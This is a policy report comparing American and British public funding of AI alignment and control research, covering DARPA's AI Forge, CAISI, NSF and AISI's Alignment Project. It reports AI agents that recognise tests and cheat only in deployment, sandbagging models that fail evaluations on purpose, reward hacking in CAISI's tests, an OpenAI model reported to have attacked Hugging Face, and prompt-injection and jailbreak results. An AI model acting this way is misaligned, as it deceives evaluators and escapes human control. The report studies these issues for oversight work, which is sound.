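Tests are a poor guide to behaviour if an agent can recognise them. Suppose the shop agent cheats on 10% of its ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly on those. In 1,000 tests, it will cheat on about ten of the 100 it doesn't recognise and on none of the other 900. The tester will measure a cheating rate of 1%, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

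DARPA's challenge on predictive testing addresses this problem by calling for tests that change over time, resemble real operations and include sudden disruptions. Testers would also look for deception and "goal drift", in which an agent gradually moves away from its original goal. DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures instead of average scores. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness and Jiang's work on rare failures deal with the same questions under the Alignment Project. More realistic tests may help only for a while, since a more capable agent may also be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real operations.

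### Whose intentions

In a military system, "human intent" mostly means the operator's intent. A weapon that does exactly what its operator wants is aligned in this sense, even if the operator has chosen the wrong target. Researchers who took up alignment to protect people from AI may not want to work on this kind of alignment.

Others welcome the connection. The person who posted Marge's letter to universities, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), on LessWrong called the work "a crucial step" towards the use of alignment research in government and the military. There is a good case for this view, because armed forces are likely to use AI agents anyway, and an agent with unintended goals can do far more damage with weapons than with a shop's mailbox. But commanders would probably also give more tasks to agents they considered dependable, so the research could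 make each use of AI safer while increasing the number of dangerous uses.

### The second cycle

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By late November 2026 it had replaced the first 15 with nine, in four groups, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The one new group is AI assurance, which concerns the evidence people need to trust a system and to keep trusting it as conditions change. The table compares the new challenges with the closest subjects from the first cycle. The matches are approximate because they are based on the new challenges' titles and guiding questions.

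| Group | Second-cycle challenge | Closest first-cycle subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Causes inside a model |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Failures after many steps |
| AI control | Enforce authorised bounds | Containment |
| AI control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerability |
| AI control | Control autonomous research and experimentation | Part of containment |
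| Adversarial robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive attackers |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption | Corrupted training data, groups of agents |
| AI assurance | Verify scientific outputs that exceed human expertise | Scientific discovery |
| AI assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive testing |

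Several subjects, including provenance, automated explanations and continual learning, no longer have their own challenge, though they may still be covered under the broader headings. The question about checking science beyond human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. It fits better there because a person can check a result without knowing how the model works inside.

The most important change for alignment is that autonomous research became a separate challenge. The first report included AI systems that run their own experiments only as one example under containment. It also listed artificial intelligence among the sciences that such systems might advance, so their experiments could include developing new AI.

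Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to train a better agent to replace it. The old agent uses its own records as training examples, including the complaints it closed without answering. The new agent learns from them that closing a complaint counts as success. Nobody intended this and no attacker was involved, but the fault has passed from one system to the next, and the owner now has to find it in a more capable agent. If AI systems did this repeatedly and quickly, a fault might spread through several generations before people noticed it.

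DARPA's guiding question for the control group is whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as military objectives change and automated AI capabilities grow. This is close to what alignment researchers mean by preventing loss of control. The challenge could also attract more ordinary work, such as safety limits for a robotic chemistry laboratory. The council's choice of projects will show which kind it prefers.

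### No known awards

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request. They show that many universities were willing to consider defence money for this kind of research, but they are weaker evidence of urgent national demand than DARPA suggested when it presented them as proof. A response took no more than eight pages and committed a university to nothing, while DARPA was offering the prospect of awards that could reach $3 million or more.

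The forum was due to open in summer 2026, and the first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that time GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges, no active Project Ventures and no published results. DARPA's programme page still showed no awards in late October. In late November the forum's website still gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule, so either the organisers had missed the date or nobody had updated the page.

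No award appears to have been made public by early December, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. AISI announced 60 awards less than seven months after launching its fund. But some American teams may already be at work. Riverside Research makes the awards as subcontracts, so a university could sign one without any announcement from DARPA.

Universities that fail in one cycle can submit a revised idea in a later one, and the organisers expect to issue a new call about every six months. If the first teams start in January 2027, they will finish in January 2028. On its timetable, DARPA will have revised its challenges about twice more before it sees any team's final results.

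## What the two institutes spend and study themselves

AISI and CAISI also employ scientists. Governments can fund alignment research by hiring scientists as well as by giving grants, so a comparison of the two countries has to include the institutes' own budgets and research.

### AISI's resources

The British institute's initial funding was £100 million (about $125 million), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger American institute. In 2025 AISI reported funding of about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) and had more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to national supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 advanced AI chips.

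AISI has no law of its own, so a future government could shrink or close it without an Act of Parliament.

The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's. That is about right if one compares the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI each year with AISI's £66 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of the government budget. This looks too high. US federal spending is about four times total UK government spending, so the US equivalent of £66 million would be about $350 million.

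### CAISI's $10 million

Reports on the US budget for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, listed $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for AI research at NIST. The appropriations explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, instead sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through CAISI. The $45 million is probably the remainder. A letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also treats CAISI's money as part of the $55 million.

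The first sum is a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million without breaking the terms. Explanatory statements are not laws, but the spending act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026), gives this one formal effect over how agencies allocate the money.

CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its appropriation therefore stayed the same when the Trump administration changed the institute's name and mandate.

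CAISI's actual budget was somewhat larger. IFP puts it at about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including money from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. NIST's budget office puts it at $11.0 million, presumably without the loan. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may since have lost about a third of its budget.

No current staff total for CAISI appears to be public, but its budget sets a rough limit on how many people it can employ. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI could have more staff if other agencies lent it some.

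An institute that only tests models needs far less computing power than a company that trains them. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, a small fraction of what Isambard-AI has. Security is harder to provide, since some tests require a copy of the model itself, which a foreign government might try to steal.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £66 million, or $88 million (2025) | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with the loan (fiscal 2026) |
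| Technical staff | More than 100 (2025) | No public figure, but money for about 43 at most (fiscal 2026) |
| Computing | Priority access to national supercomputers (2025) | No public figure |
| Legal basis | Set up by ministers, without an Act (2023) | Set up by the Commerce Department, with a bill before Congress (2026) |

### The fiscal 2027 budget

CAISI is one of the few parts of NIST that the Trump administration wants to expand. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's request to Congress for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, though IFP gives the request as $27 million. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by about 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding local projects that members of Congress add.

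The extra money would pay for tests of commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studies of Chinese models, and assessments of how fast AI is advancing. Gates and Szakal also list promoting American AI abroad. Their summary includes "collaborative research" on securing commercial AI but nothing specifically on alignment.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered less, up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for a grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location, which would help the government detect chips smuggled abroad. The committee is thus willing to have NIST pay outside researchers from CAISI's budget, but not for alignment research in this case.

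Congress had not agreed on a final figure by early December. The temporary law that funds the government was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies near the previous year's funding level, so CAISI was probably still working with about $10 million a year.

### How much would be enough

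A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year and could provide less.

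Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported.

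Obernolte also gave a reason related to misalignment. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte called this a "loss of control" and said it made CAISI's work more urgent.

Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more money, particularly to recruit experts who can earn much more in industry. Earlier he had seemed to want CAISI to have a narrower role. Hansen, writing for the news site MeriTalk, quoted him as saying that it should concentrate on standards, which NIST is "really good at". By July he was calling model testing important work that needed resources.

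Two outside estimates are close to Obernolte's figure. IFP calculated that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. It found the minimal version would be too small to work with DARPA. If that is right, CAISI has too few people to contribute much to AI Forge, although it is one of the programme's three lead agencies.

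Even the $84 million version would not be a large research funder. IFP sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. If staff and overheads come to about $71 million, that means around $7 million for outside experts and a little under $6 million for computing. By comparison, AISI awarded £27 million (about $36 million) through the Alignment Project, though in a single round rather than every year.

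The Federation of American Scientists proposed an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million for an enlarged institute that would both conduct and fund research on alignment and control. That would be much closer to the British model, but neither the House bill, as reported, nor the administration's request includes such a duty.

### Whether CAISI has paid for alignment research

CAISI appears never to have paid an outside group to do alignment research. Its known arrangements with outsiders are mostly agreements to share work. AI companies voluntarily let it test their models, and it advises the agency that buys software for the federal government on how to evaluate AI.

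CAISI has also signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can provide its partner with staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so the agreement cannot serve as a grant. A professor who wanted to study why the shop's agent closes complaints could get CAISI's help in this way, but she would have to find money for salaries elsewhere.

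With a budget of $10 million to $15 million, CAISI could hardly have run a programme as large as the Alignment Project without giving up most of its own work. It might, however, have awarded a small contract that nobody publicised.

### What AISI studies

AISI's alignment team works largely on theory, including the debate methods prominent in the Alignment Project's agenda. It wants to be able to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Other AISI teams look for misaligned behaviour in existing models and test ways to contain it.

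One of their concerns is sandbagging. Suppose the shop's owner will let her agent issue refunds only if a test shows that it is bad at hacking. An agent that is good at hacking could fail the test on purpose to get permission to issue refunds.

In December 2025 Jordan Taylor of AISI and colleagues published an experiment on whether testers could catch such a model. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. It learned little from the models' answers because the first team had taught the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Looking at the models' internal activity was more promising, but the first team had found ways to defeat those methods too.

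Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

Researchers trained the sandbagging models in this experiment to underperform, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch. Still, the result matters for any institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, as both AISI and CAISI do. A low score may be falsely reassuring unless the testers can also train the model, which requires the company's permission if the model is closed.

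In a 2026 study, AISI researchers tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research. The Alignment Project funds outsiders to study similar open questions about models' goals.

### What CAISI studies

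A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) divides CAISI's testing into four types:

- general abilities such as software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- abilities that matter for national security, in cyber, chemistry and biology;
- rapid tests of new Chinese models;
- the security of AI agents against new kinds of attack.

None of these is specifically about misalignment, but CAISI's researchers have come across it while running the tests. The institute used an AI tool to search the records of its earlier coding and cybersecurity tests, and described on its research blog how AI agents cheat.

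The researchers distinguished two kinds of cheating. In one, the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't look. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions to hacking puzzles, and others looked up newer versions of a program in which a human had already fixed the fault. In the other, the agent exploits the way the test is scored. On one cybersecurity test, agents crashed a server with a crude flood of traffic when they were supposed to find a particular weakness.

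Exploiting the scoring is reward hacking, as were the shop agent's false closures. CAISI was mainly interested in whether its measurements were accurate. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tests but cheats on five of those, its real score is 35%, and a buyer who relied on the 40% would overestimate the agent. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agent cheated, and whether it would also cheat in a job where nobody reads the records. CAISI's work provides good evidence for that research, though CAISI did not study the causes itself.

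CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are better known. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

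These results concern outside attack and misuse, not misalignment. The comparison also served a commercial purpose, as Lutnick used it to argue against relying on foreign AI. The numbers may still be right, but an institute with a duty to promote American AI is not a neutral judge of foreign models. NIST says CAISI has since assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

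Some of its newer work is more relevant to loss of control. In autumn 2026 it published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents while developers are training and testing AI, which is when a model may first do something unexpected.

### Testing together

The two institutes still cooperate. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), they jointly looked for security faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies made improvements as a result.

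OpenAI's account has the most detail. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on a customer's behalf, and found two new weaknesses. An attacker who combined them with planted instructions could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites she had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports of faults.

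Neither institute needed to take a position on misaligned AI to do this work. They carried out another joint exercise in 2026.

### CAISI in the White House's plans

On 2 June 2026, a day after the announcement of AI Forge, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order with a 90-day access period.

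CAISI had been testing models before release since the Biden administration, but the order does not mention it. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the institute had recently announced new testing agreements with companies, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer who served in the Obama administration, told Axios that people would ask whether CAISI's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". Davis Wright Tremaine expected the role to be redefined, because so much of the government's technical expertise is at CAISI.

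The order could lead to some research money, though for security rather than alignment. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grant funds that could go to developers of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, then wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and work alongside the NSA. He argued that open results help other researchers. This is also true for alignment, because outside scientists cannot build on classified tests.

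If there was a ban, it was incomplete or did not last. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after Budd's concerns arose, since Z.ai did not release GLM-5.2 until 16 June. But both models are Chinese, so a rule against publishing results on American models could still be in force, and it would be hard to detect from outside.

On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, a safety pact with Trump. They agreed to have internal controls that ensure their technology behaves as intended, which is close to a definition of alignment, and to hire outside auditors to check them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the pact is voluntary and has no stated penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings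 private.

Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to check the auditors' work, but the published terms do not appear to assign it any task. They also do not appear to include money for research, though companies may spend more on alignment to pass their audits.

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the three runs the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Neither a role for CAISI in the force nor a budget for alignment research appears to be public.

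## The programmes compared on the same measures

This comparison of external funding covers the Alignment Project, AI Forge and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It leaves out CAISI, which appears not to have paid for any outside alignment research. The table shows where each programme stood in early December 2026. Currency conversions use a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on GovConExec's February valuation of the UK fund at just over $36.3 million.

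| Measure | Alignment Project | AI Forge | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum committed | £27 million ($36.3 million) | Unknown | $20 million planned |
| Sum awarded | £27 million | None known | $10.9 million in the first round, second round unknown |
| Public share | Unknown, at most 79% | Unknown | 75% planned |
| Number of awards | 60 | None known | 11 in the first round, at least 2 in the second |
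| Average award | £450,000 ($605,000) | Unknown, first-cycle cap of $1.5 million | $991,000 in the first round |
| Length | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | 12 months | Up to 3 or 4 years |
| Eligible countries | Any, subject to checks | United States | United States |
| Stated purpose | Reduce risks from misaligned AI | Make AI understandable, controllable and secure for national security | Design AI systems that are safe and resilient |
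| Rights in results | Recipients own them, the fund gets a free licence | Permissive open-source licence expected | Unknown |
| Another round | Unlikely in 2026, unknown after that | Expected about every six months, no current date | No, the programme has closed |

NSF's terms on rights were probably close to the British ones. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities can normally own the inventions they make with federal money, and the government gets a free licence to use them.

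The average UK award is £450,000, or about $605,000 (£27 million, or $36.3 million, across 60 awards). The average NSF award is about $1 million ($10.9 million across 11 awards). AI Forge has no average yet, but about 24 awards of $1.5 million each would match the UK total.

Of the two sets of awards made so far, NSF's are larger but last much longer. An NSF award of $991,000 over three or four years provides about $250,000 to $330,000 a year. An average UK grant provides about $300,000 a year if the project lasts two years and $605,000 if it lasts one. An AI Forge team at the cap would have $1.5 million for its single year, about five times what a typical NSF team can spend in a year. AI Forge therefore suits a large group that can start at once, while NSF's money suited a professor with a few students.

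Award sizes also varied widely around these averages. AISI offered between £50,000 and £1 million, and each of the four Canadian awards of C$165,000 is worth less than a quarter of the UK average. NSF limited ordinary awards to $800,000, so even 11 awards at that limit would have totalled only $8.8 million. At least three of its teams must therefore have received more, under the higher limit for projects that tested their methods on a working system.

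### What the figures leave out

The number of AI Forge awards that would match the UK fund depends on what one counts. Each row of the next table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Calculation | Matching AI Forge awards |
|---|---|---|
| Published total, no adjustment | $36.3 million ÷ $1.5 million | 24 |
| The £27 million includes £5 million in computing credits | $29.6 million ÷ $1.5 million | 20 |
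| Only money for research counts, after overheads | $30.3 million ÷ $968,000 | 31 |
| The pound is worth $1.25 or $1.45 | $33.8 million or $39.2 million ÷ $1.5 million | 23 or 26 |
| OpenAI's £5.6 million does not count | $28.8 million ÷ $1.5 million | 19 |

Computing is the hardest item to compare. The £27 million, which the AI Security Institute described as money for "people, time, compute and collaboration", may or may not include the AWS credits. If it does, the average cash grant falls to about £367,000. AI Forge pays for computing on top of its cap, so its largest awards are worth more than $1.5 million.

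Overheads leave less of the American awards for research than their size suggests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gave applicants three options: claim no overheads, add 20% of labour costs, or calculate a figure and have AISI review it. AISI encouraged the 20% option by promising to process those grants much faster. If a project spends everything on salaries and takes that option, £375,000 of an average £450,000 grant goes to the research. An AI Forge award of $1.5 million leaves about $968,000 for research if the university charges overheads of 55% of direct costs. Some UK grants will have higher overheads, since applicants, particularly American universities, could calculate their own.

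The exchange rate affects the researchers as well as the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets and pays every grant in sterling, and foreign applicants had to convert their costs at the Bank of England's rate on the day they applied. Suppose a Stanford team needed $600,000 and asked for £448,000 at $1.34 to the pound. If the pound then fell to $1.27, the team would receive about $569,000 and have to find the other $31,000 elsewhere. It could not have budgeted for this because AISI does not pay contingency costs.

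The UK total includes private money. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only cash contribution from a company with a published figure. Subtracting it leaves £21.4 million, or 79% of the total, but the public share must be lower because other private funders also contributed. DARPA said that a forum that includes companies would "fund, guide, and manage" AI Forge's projects, but it is unclear whether the companies will provide any of the money.

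### How much of AI Forge is about misalignment

The matching figure of 24 is also too generous because it counts every AI Forge award as alignment research. No awards are known, so the programme can be judged only by its questions.

The table sorts the first 15 challenges by two tests, based on DARPA's published descriptions. Under the strict test, a challenge counts only if it involves work on systems whose own goals go wrong. The broad test also counts work on any tool that would help people detect or correct such a system, even if DARPA wants the tool for another purpose. Borderline cases are marked after the answer used in the count.

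| Challenge | Strict test | Broad test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| Causes inside a model | No | Yes | Could find the mechanism behind an unwanted goal |
| Failures after many steps | No | Yes | Covers gradual drift in behaviour, whatever its cause |
| Automated explanations | No | Yes | Would let people examine more models |
| AI agents | No (borderline) | Yes | Covers how agents form goals, but not wrong goals in particular |
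| Scientific discovery | No | Yes (borderline) | Includes oversight of AI beyond human expertise, mainly to check its results |
| **AI control** | | | |
| Steerability | Yes | Yes | Names misspecified and misgeneralised goals as causes of failure |
| Provenance | No | Yes | Could show which change to a system introduced a fault |
| Containment | Yes | Yes | Assumes an agent's goals may differ from its operator's |
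| Correction during use | No (borderline) | Yes | Redirects agents that depart from their operator's intent, for any reason |
| Predictive testing | Yes (borderline) | Yes | Includes tests for deception and goal drift |
| **Adversarial robustness** | | | |
| Corrupted training data | No | No (borderline) | Tests for planted backdoors might also reveal accidental goals |
| Adaptive attackers | No | No | Concerns outside attack |
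| Groups of agents | No | No (borderline) | Ways to isolate a hijacked agent might also work on a misaligned one |
| Continual learning | No | No | Protects learning from malicious data |
| Measurement | No | No | Measures resistance to attack |

Three of the 15 challenges (20%) pass the strict test and ten (67%) pass the broad one. If the borderline cases were judged differently, the strict count could range from two to five and the broad count from nine to 12.

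Work on correcting an agent while it is running can be hard to classify. DARPA suggests that an operator could take away the agent's tools or change its internal activity directly. Neither method requires anyone to know why the agent went wrong, so a team could build an excellent system of this kind without learning anything about misalignment.

Containment passes the strict test because DARPA gives misaligned goals as a main reason for it, but a secure sandbox does not change those goals. If the test required research on the goals themselves, only steerability would clearly pass.

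The strict count also depends on the background paragraphs in DARPA's report. Each challenge has a one-sentence "driving question", and none of the 15 mentions a system with the wrong goals. So a university could answer any of them in full without studying misalignment, and the amount of alignment research will depend on which proposals the Governing Council picks.

The broad test is closer to the scope the AI Security Institute set for its own fund. The institute's guidance for applicants covers containment as well as work on goals, and it also told applicants that software and hardware security was in scope if linked to risks from AI. Of the nine Alignment Project awards whose subjects are known in some detail, seven count as misalignment work under a rule much like the strict test, and all nine would pass the broad one.

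If AI Forge divided its awards evenly among the challenges, it would take about 36 awards at the cap, rather than 24, for the share that passes the broad test to match the whole UK fund. On the strict test it would take about 121, or 94 if only seven-ninths of the UK money counts. An even division is unlikely, but the choice of test changes the result much more than overheads or exchange rates do.

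### Theory or field use

The AI Security Institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments. Andrea Lincoln, one of its advisers, argues for theory on the institute's website for the fund. She favours "provable guarantees" because an alignment method has to be "robust to optimization pressure", meaning that it must hold up even though training tends to exploit any gap. A proof can rule out a whole class of gaps, including ones that 1,000 tests could miss, if its assumptions are true of the real system.

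AISI's grant terms suit theoretical work less well than its stated policy does. AISI would pay a doctoral student to work on a project but would not fund a full four-year doctorate, and it ends the grant agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university. These terms are easier for theorists who already have a permanent post and a half-finished idea than for someone who needs to build a research group.

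AI Forge favours methods usable in the field. In its June request, DARPA asked universities about their partnerships with defence contractors and for examples of research that had become products or part of an established military programme. It used the answers to list interested universities, not to decide whom to fund, so a theorist without such contacts may still be able to win funding.

The case for this design is that correcting an agent is easier in a laboratory than in military use. A researcher can usually pause the agent and study its records for a week, while the operator of a military system may have only a few seconds and part of the information. DARPA wants methods that work under those conditions, and a team that tests its ideas there from the start will find out sooner if they fail. The team should also be able to study larger models than most academics can afford.

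NSF asked for both mathematical rigour and evidence from whole systems, and gave teams longer to produce them. Three or four years is enough to train a student, try an approach that fails and begin again, but AI changes a lot in that time. A team that began a four-year project in late 2023 will finish in late 2027, when results about the models it started with may be mostly of historical interest. General theory should last better, which is an argument for giving theorists the longest grants.

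### Foreign or domestic teams

The argument for an international competition like AISI's is strong in a small field, because the best person to work on a problem may well live abroad and a safer training method is useful wherever somebody invents it. But when the UK fund pays for a Stanford project, some of the benefit stays at Stanford, including the trained students and the experience. Britain gets a licence to use the results and a working relationship with the team.

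The American rules keep those benefits in the United States. Matthew Marge, who runs AI Forge, said that universities "cultivate our nation's future talent", and a programme that trains citizens and permanent residents is more likely to produce people who can later work on classified systems. DARPA expects teams to share their results openly, so the restriction mostly affects who learns to do the work. It also excludes foreign specialists who could have done that work better.

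AISI accepted any number of distinct applications from one institution, while DARPA's AI Forge accepts only one per cycle. If the best alignment researchers are concentrated in a few departments, more of them will get funding under AISI's rule. DARPA's rule is better for bringing in universities that have never worked on alignment, though their teams would have only a year to learn it.

### Open questions or set ones

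An AI Forge proposal must address one challenge from DARPA's list. AISI published a much longer list of questions but was open to "innovative topics relevant to AI safety" outside it. NSF let applicants choose the problem and set conditions for the evidence.

Open questions make sense when nobody knows which approach will work. An economist or cryptographer may see a problem that AISI's staff have missed, and a fund with 60 projects can succeed even if many of them fail, as long as a few ideas work. But the 60 results may be hard to compare or combine.

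When a programme sets the questions, several teams can work on the same problem, and a future user can judge whether any of them has solved it. DARPA also revises its questions regularly, so a badly chosen one should not last long. But the people who set the questions can build their own plans into them. The containment challenge calls for limits on an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", which assumes that such limits exist. A researcher who doubts this would find it easier to apply to AISI than to DARPA.

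## Why the two governments chose differently

No official document appears to explain why the UK set up an alignment fund and the US did not. Ministers and advisers in both countries often discussed AI risk in 2025 and 2026, but they were defending their own governments' policies and did not compare the two. Any explanation has to be inferred from their remarks on related subjects and from the order of events.

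Both governments have supported work on AI safety, so British concern and American indifference can't explain why they chose differently. NSF invited proposals on safe AI more than two years before AISI opened its fund. The UK launched that fund five months after dropping "safety" from the institute's name. A week before the launch, the Trump administration, which disliked the word even more, recommended research on controlling AI.

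### Two meanings of "security"

The two governments may have meant different things by security. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that he was talking about risks to the British people, "their way of life" and the country's sovereignty and stability. This definition covers harm whether or not anybody intends it, so he could count the loss of human control as a security risk along with cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

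He gave much the same reason when he launched the fund that July, describing alignment in the UK government's announcement as central to the institute's work "since day one" to protect national security. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, warned in the same announcement that misaligned, highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

American politicians talked more about enemies. In *Remarks*, his speech to the AI summit in Paris three days before Kyle's speech, Vance (2025) accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to block them. He ended by comparing AI to a sabre he had held that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones.

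A sabre does nothing until somebody picks it up, so Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre covers only harm that a person sets out to cause. That includes the stranger who plants hidden instructions for the online shop's agent and the owner who asks it to write fake bank emails, but not the agent closing complaints without being asked.

Lutnick's views are harder to find in his own words. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, lists the tasks he gave CAISI in June 2025. They closely match CAISI's published mandate and do not mention misaligned AI. The title of his announcement calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", presumably because he thought its predecessor supported neither innovation nor science.

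Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued against focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks". Speculative risks are almost the opposite of the "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's mandate. Kratsios would probably consider a future loss of control over AI speculative, but he did not mention it, and the "obsessions" he named were climate and equity.

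| Official | Occasion | Dangers he stressed | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle | Munich, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | Included |
| Irving | Launch of the Alignment Project, July 2025 | Capable systems that people cannot control | His main concern |
| Vance | Paris, February 2025 | Excessive regulation, censorship, hostile regimes | Not mentioned |
| Lutnick | Tasks for CAISI, June 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, adversaries' AI | Not mentioned |
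| Kratsios | New Delhi, February 2026 | Fear of AI, central control, slow adoption | Not mentioned |

These statements fit what each government did next. Kyle counted loss of control as a security risk in February 2025 and in July launched a fund for research on it. The White House chose a defence agency to lead its programme, and a third of the first AI Forge challenges were about attacks from outside.

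The contrast is much weaker below the political level, though. DARPA's first AI Forge report calls keeping AI controllable "a critical technical and national security challenge", and one aim of the control research is to prepare for "future, more capable AI systems". The House Science Committee's briefing describes robustness as resistance to adversaries such as China, but AI control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control".

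Nonnecke made a similar argument in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. She wrote that even developers often can't explain a model's output, and called this "a serious national security risk" because defence and intelligence agencies can't rely on unpredictable systems. Her argument doesn't depend on there being an enemy, and neither does that of Obernolte, the Republican congressman who in July 2026 described an OpenAI model's attack on another company as a loss of control.

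The meaning of security could still have been decisive if the two governments wanted to protect different people. DARPA is mainly concerned with the operator and the mission, so it would want the shop's owner to be able to depend on her agent. Kyle's definition also covers her customers and everyone else who might suffer if agents like hers stopped obeying. This difference explains well why AI Forge serves military users, but not why no civilian agency in Washington paid for similar research on the public's behalf, even though NSF had done so in 2023.

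### Party politics

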